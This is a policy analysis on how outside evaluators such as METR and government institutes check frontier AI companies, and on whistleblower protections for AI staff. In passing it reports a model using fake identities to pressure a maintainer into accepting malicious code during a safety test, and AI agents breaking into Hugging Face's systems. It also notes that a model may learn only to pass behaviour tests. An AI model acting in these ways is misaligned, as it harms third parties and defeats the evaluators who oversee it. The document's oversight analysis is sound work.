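| Team on site, from October | Redact material in set categories | Whether METR thinks a redaction is justified |

The effect of the new terms is not yet clear. If "the design of its models" covers estimates of algorithmic progress, Anthropic could remove much of the same evidence again. METR's right to object in public would then be the main safeguard.

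GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that all frontier developers start hosting teams of evaluators with inside access now. The teams would examine how companies monitor their internal AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models have the goals their developers intended. They would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months. GovAI also wants a clear procedure for escalating serious findings, because without one, evaluators who discover an urgent danger might have to choose between breaking their agreement and waiting for the next report.

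### How independent is METR?

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners if it dislikes their findings. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. An accountant would normally have to withdraw from auditing people they had lived with or dated. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

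METR takes steps to limit these conflicts. Anthropic did not pay METR for the autumn assessment, though it gave METR free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse data. One member of the team had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

METR has also criticised the company in public, notably in its reviews of the February and August risk reports, so its ties do not prevent serious criticism. But its account of the pilot suggests that it has held back some milder criticism, and the reviews cannot show how much. METR has noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access.

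Financial ties between evaluators and firms are easier to address than friendships. In a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) compared two ways of auditing factory pollution. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Under the alternative, auditors were randomly assigned to factories and received fixed fees from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

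Governments could copy this by charging AI developers a levy and assigning the evaluators. But nobody can yet judge whether an AI system will stay under control as reliably as an inspector can recheck a chimney's emissions with a second instrument. For this reason, Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature. Researchers do not yet agree on how to measure the risk of losing control of AI, so evaluators lack the settled standards that financial auditors apply. A model that does well on a test of its behaviour may also have learned only to pass that test.

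Cotra concludes that companies should make the evidence itself public, because researchers can't develop good standards if they have to rely on somebody's private judgment. The public loses little by trusting an evaluator's word that a company ran the tests it promised, because almost any competent evaluator could confirm that. Cotra's argument is stronger for a claim that AI causes 80% of a speedup, which rests on a judgment that METR's own team found difficult. Other researchers might well have weighed the same evidence differently. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes that access is not enough without expertise and tests that others can repeat.

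Secrecy agreements also limit what evaluators can say publicly outside their reports. METR tells its staff not to comment on AI companies based on non-public information and warns them about forecasting on public prediction markets when they may have inside knowledge of the subject. Researchers working on an unreleased model call it by an animal name, even among themselves. These precautions are sensible, but they mean that when researchers join an evaluator, the public gains their official findings and loses much of what they might otherwise have said in interviews, on panels and in forecasting tournaments.

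### Government institutes

A government institute does not need a company's money, and its staff can examine classified threats that a nonprofit cannot. It can also produce findings that the company would not have wanted. Bot Mutiny reports that during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into accepting malicious code.

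But the British institute depends on companies to cooperate. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model for testing. This raised fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review frontier models. METR published its assessment of Mythos 5.1 the same month, so Anthropic had not rejected all outside testing. But if companies can choose their evaluators, they can avoid the ones they expect to be strict. The refusal did not end Anthropic's relationship with the institute, and White's December letter still described their work together as important.

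The European Commission has more legal power. Under the AI Act, it can demand information from the makers of general-purpose models and evaluate a model itself if that information is insufficient. Its AI Office still needs people who know what to ask for, and METR gives it technical help. The US government has shown that it can force a company to withdraw a model, but it has not explained what its tests cover, so the public learns little from the results.

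| Body | Can it insist on access? | Main weakness as a stand-in for the public |
|---|---|---|
| METR | No | It needs the companies' goodwill to continue its work |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | A company can decline to submit a model |
| European Commission's AI Office | Yes, by law | It relies partly on outside expertise |
| US government | In practice, yes | It keeps the terms of its testing secret |

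Governments also have interests of their own. A government that wants its country to lead in AI may be reluctant to announce that a domestic company's model is dangerous, and an intelligence agency may want to use the abilities that evaluators discover. If a nonprofit and a government institute both examined a company, they would at least have different reasons to stay quiet.

### Would more evaluators help?

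If one evaluator catches 80% of unsafe companies and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, adding a second that is equally accurate and works independently would raise those shares to 96% and 19%, counting any company that either one flags. The evaluators would therefore need a way to resolve disagreements. The benefit disappears if both miss the same unsafe companies, which could easily happen if they read the same documents, interview the same people and trust the same internal benchmarks.

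Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and has held early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. These groups will add more if each can choose which evidence to examine. Two evaluators could also answer the same question separately and publish on the same day, so that neither could adjust its conclusions to match the other's. For the autumn assessment, Anthropic could have shown the unredacted report to a rival evaluator and asked whether the evidence supported METR's conclusion. That would have taken much less work than a second investigation and disclosed nothing more to the public.

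Staffing is a problem even when evaluators examine a single question. METR's autumn assessment took about 27 weeks of one person's time. Repeating it every quarter at four companies would take around ten people working full time, and that would not cover security, biological risks or the behaviour of new models. AI companies also want to hire the people who can do this work, as the job offer to a member of METR's team illustrates.

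Every additional evaluator is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys in March 2026, which gave access to public AI models, and that in May others searched its systems for weaknesses and tried to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. If each organisation that holds a company's secrets has a 2% chance of losing them in a given year, the chance that at least one of five will lose them is nearly 10%. GovAI expects on-site work to be more secure, because evaluators can study the evidence without taking it out of the company's systems. Legislators could use the same arrangement to read an unredacted report in a secure room and leave without a copy.

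## What can whistleblowers add?

Outside evaluators see only what a company agrees to show them. Employees see much of the rest in their daily work, and any of them could tell a regulator or a journalist without the company's permission. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists whistleblower protection, along with outside evaluation, as a way to learn more than developers choose to disclose.

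Whistleblowers can reveal facts that nobody outside the company had, such as a failed test. A company also has a reason not to make false statements if it knows its staff might expose them. Disclosures are rare, but the threat of one applies to everything a company publishes, so outsiders can put more trust in its statements even if nobody ever speaks out.

### When misreporting pays

Suppose a company would gain G by publishing a misleading account of a test and lose L if an employee exposed it. If n employees know the truth and each has an independent chance q of speaking, the chance that at least one does is

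P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

and misreporting pays if

G > L × P

Suppose a company would gain $50 million by misreporting and lose $500 million if exposed, so that misreporting pays if the chance of exposure is below 10%. If each informed employee has an independent 1% chance of speaking, the chance of exposure is 9.6% with ten such employees and 10.5% with eleven, so the eleventh makes honesty the better choice. With a hundred, the chance is 63%, and misreporting would pay only if the gain were above $317 million. The size of the loss matters just as much. If the company's only loss were California's maximum fine of $1 million, misreporting would be profitable even if exposure were certain, so most of the deterrence has to come from lost customers, lawsuits and reputational damage.

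Employees' silence is also evidence. Suppose outsiders think there is a 20% chance that a company's reassuring statement is false, and that each employee who knew it was false would have a 1% chance of speaking out, independently of the others. If a hundred employees would know and none has spoken, outsiders can lower their estimate to about 8%. If only five would know, they can lower it only to about 19%.

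Companies often divide up sensitive knowledge for good security reasons, but this weakens the threat of exposure. It reduces n, the number of people who know, and makes each of them less willing to talk because a leak is easier to trace. With five informed employees who each have a 0.5% chance of speaking, the chance of exposure is about 2.5%, and misreporting is profitable whenever the gain is above about $12 million. Sometimes no single person knows enough to report anything. The tester who saw a bad result may not know what the company told the regulator, and the person who wrote to the regulator may not have seen the result. If AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people will be able to notice misreporting.

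The formula also assumes that employees decide independently. Suppose there is a 50% chance that staff trust the legal protections and each has a 2% chance of speaking, and a 50% chance that they all fear retaliation and nobody speaks. Each employee's average chance of speaking is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of a hundred speaks falls from 63% to 43%, and it cannot exceed 50% however many employees there are. People may also wait for a colleague to go first, a problem the sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed in 1985 as the "volunteer's dilemma". If speaking would harm each person half as much as the truth coming out would benefit them, his model gives a 75% chance that at least one of two people speaks, but only slightly more than 50% in a large group.

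### Who may tell what to whom

California's SB 53 is the main American law on whistleblowing about frontier AI. Congress has considered a broader bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, but has not passed it. In Europe, the general Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

| | SB 53 (in force) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | EU directive (in force) |
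|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents; other employees only if they report a breach of law | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants, shareholders and volunteers, as well as relatives and helpers who could suffer for it |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of federal law involving AI; failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger; security flaws that could let someone steal advanced AI | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act |
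| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to act | The company, national authorities or the EU's AI Office; in some cases the public |
| Remedy for retaliation | Damages, legal fees and court orders; a fine of up to $10,000 | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees | Compensation and interim relief, under national law |

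A California law helps whistleblowers in court. Once an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

It is less clear which employees get the full protection. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a court could read the definition to include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team. The California State Assembly analysis shows that late amendments removed contractors, who often do safety testing. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticised the late changes for narrowing the law's advertised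 protection.

Legisletter's *S. 1792* shows no action on the federal bill since May 2025, when senators introduced it and it was referred to a Senate committee. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says that two of the bill's sponsors proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. A draft of wider AI legislation, the Office of Representative Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also has a section on retaliation. In mid-October the National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for Congress to pass the original bill.

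The EU's AI Office opened its own reporting channel in November 2025. People who work with a developer can report anonymously in any official EU language and stay anonymous while answering follow-up questions. The EU's whistleblower directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without openly breaking it, and it protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. But the directive works through the laws of the member states, so a researcher employed in San Francisco can report to the AI Office but probably cannot rely on European law if the company then fires them.

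### Alarming but legal

Suppose an employee learns that AI has doubled the pace of the company's research and that the company has told nobody. This may be the most important fact the public lacks, but the doubling breaks no law. To be protected under SB 53, the employee would have to work in a job the law covers and have reasonable cause to believe that the situation posed a specific danger of a catastrophe. LawAI worries that people will stay silent because nobody can calculate whether a new kind of risk would exceed the law's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It notes that New York's whistleblower law, by contrast, covers a serious danger to even one person.

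Sayidali and colleagues give a case closer to real events. If an OpenAI employee had foreseen that the company's AI agents could break into Hugging Face's systems and had warned a government body, it is unclear whether current law would have protected them. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill in the U.S. Senate, would help because it covers dangers as well as crimes. However, its text requires the employee to report a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, propose deleting those words. With them, an employee would have to establish both that the danger exists and that the company's response was inadequate, and the company could cite any response, however cosmetic, as a defence.

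Protecting the employee doesn't guarantee that the warning reaches the public. SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law. Starting in January 2027, the attorney general will publish only an anonymized, combined summary of them each year. According to LawAI, the attorney general also has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has not broken the law.

Making the concealment illegal would also close the gap. SB 53 already forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so any employee with reasonable cause can report one. LawAI notes that this lets staff correct their company's published claims for the first time, though only by telling the authorities. If California adopted the recommendation that companies disclose how far they have automated their research, hiding a doubling would be a violation that any employee could report.

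Disclosure laws and whistleblower protection therefore depend on each other. In a December 2025 letter, Transparency International U.S. (2025) and other groups opposed any deal in which Congress would protect whistleblowers but override the states' AI laws. They argued that employees would then have few violations to report and little reason to expect anyone to act. The federal bill has a similar problem even without such a deal. As Gitau and colleagues note, it covers breaches of federal law but not state law, and the states have passed most of the American rules on frontier AI.

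### OpenAI's departing staff

In 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo, who later helped write *AI 2027*, refused, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million. OpenAI backed down after the press reported the terms.

That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns and that whistleblower laws did not help, because many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to let staff contact the board, regulators and an independent expert body anonymously, and to support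 open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed.

Companies accepted some of this. OpenAI released former staff from the agreements and later published a policy on raising concerns. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained similar clauses and said it would not enforce them. Its October 2024 safety policy promised staff a way to report breaches anonymously. These commitments deal mainly with internal complaints and criticism, and don't give employees a general right to publish confidential evidence.

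Confidentiality agreements can deter people even when no court would enforce them. A US Government Accountability Office report cited by Sayidali and colleagues found that employees often do not know that such terms are unenforceable. The federal AI bill would help someone who had already spoken, by preventing the company from using a contract to take away their protection. In finance, a Securities and Exchange Commission rule goes further and punishes companies for imposing a silencing agreement at all, and one company paid $18 million. SB 53 also forbids contracts that prevent disclosure, but only for the employees and reports it covers.

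### The October dismissals

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". A week earlier, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) had relayed reports that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives the fullest account of both sides.

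OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. It gave no details of what they had shared.

The researchers dispute this. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to a letter the three wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said OpenAI had given him no further explanation.

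Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because the messages, the policy and the investigation's findings are private. Both accounts could be partly true. A company can authorise an employee to talk to an evaluator and still object to them sharing a particular document, and it can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who have annoyed it. A reviewer whom both sides accept could read the messages and say whether they broke the policy, without publishing them.

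Whistleblower law would probably not have settled the matter. METR is not a regulator, a law enforcement agency or a supervisor, so SB 53 and the federal bill do not protect disclosures to it. The evaluator's staff have little protection either. The federal bill defines an employer as someone who pays the worker, and Gitau and colleagues point out that this excludes evaluators' staff who want to report a developer that gave them access. They propose protecting anyone who has access to a non-public system under a written agreement. Legislators could also protect employees who answer an invited evaluator's questions honestly, which would matter a great deal for assessments that rely on interviews.

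The researchers said they feared that communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement at OpenAI. If so, the public is less likely to learn of false statements by the company, even if the dismissals were justified. For example, if the communications halved each employee's chance of exposing a false statement from 1% to 0.5%, the chance that at least one of a hundred informed employees would expose it would fall from 63% to 39%. In the earlier example, outsiders who hear no complaint should then put the chance that the company's statement is false at 13% instead of 8%. OpenAI therefore has its own reasons to show that it acted fairly.

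An earlier dismissal left the same uncertainty. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a risky product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objection and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed about 17% of the cases, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%. Journalists and industry regulators also exposed many. Auditors exposed fewer cases than employees despite having formal access and a duty to look, which is a reason not to rely only on evaluators. The study could not count frauds that nobody discovered.

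Financial rewards made a large difference to whether employees exposed fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can receive up to 30% of what it recovers. These rewards are often available in health care because the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there, compared with 14% in industries without such rewards. Health care differs from other industries in other ways too, but the gap is large. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections* attributes around 70% of federal civil fraud recoveries between 1987 and 2023, or nearly $53 billion, to whistleblower tips. However, the firm represents whistleblowers, and measuring recoveries in dollars gives more weight to the kind of case that pays a reward.

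Some evidence also supports the indirect benefit. The accounting researcher Jaron Wilde found in 2017 that companies accused by a whistleblower became less likely to misreport their finances than similar companies, and that the difference lasted at least two years.

These rewards would be hard to copy for AI because a warning about a dangerous model, unlike a report of fraud, usually produces no money to recover. A reward of a fifth of California's maximum fine would be $200,000, a tenth of what Kokotajlo risked. Gitau and colleagues propose fining companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue for violating the whistleblower law, or up to $200 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. Fines of that size could fund substantial rewards. But a reward tied to a fine gives people nothing for reporting a danger that breaks no law, and it could tempt someone to delay reporting a violation until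 the fine would be larger.

### What can go wrong

Sincere employees can be mistaken. Some at Anthropic were at first wrong about Mythos Preview's research contributions. If a company has done nothing wrong but each of its 1,000 employees has a one-in-a-thousand chance of raising a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is 63%. An authentic document can also mislead if the next test reversed the result it describes. Someone therefore has to check whistleblowers' reports, and LawAI thinks California's agencies need more specialised expertise to do so.

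A leak can also release something dangerous, such as instructions for making a biological weapon. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* favours the federal bill over SB 53 partly because the bill protects more people and more kinds of report while safeguarding trade secrets. But when reports go to officials, the public depends on those officials to act. Gitau and colleagues would protect people who go public if other reporting has failed or would be futile, or if the danger is serious and imminent, much as European law does.

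Employees can also warn the public without revealing secrets. In September 2026, a researcher's resignation from Anthropic over existential risk went viral (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Anthropic's chief executive then published his call for the industry to slow down, though the resignation may not have prompted it. The public learns from such a resignation that an insider was worried enough to leave, but still can't examine the evidence. Colleagues who saw the same evidence and stayed may have judged it differently.

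Companies may respond to a leak by telling fewer people. If a company cuts the number who know about its test results from 100 to 20, the chance that one of them exposes the next false statement falls from 63% to 18%. Safety staff may lose access to results they need, and evaluators will learn less from interviews. An employee who leaks something trivial can therefore make it harder for the public to learn something important later.

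The person who speaks up usually suffers most for it. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that in 82% of cases where the employee's name was known, the employee said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities. AI staff have more to lose than most, because much of their pay comes in shares and some depend on their employer for a visa. Gitau and colleagues propose adding protection for equity and visas to the federal bill, and presuming that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation unless the company proves otherwise. Such details can decide whether a law works. Officials dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the Enron scandal, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary of the listed company, not the company itself.
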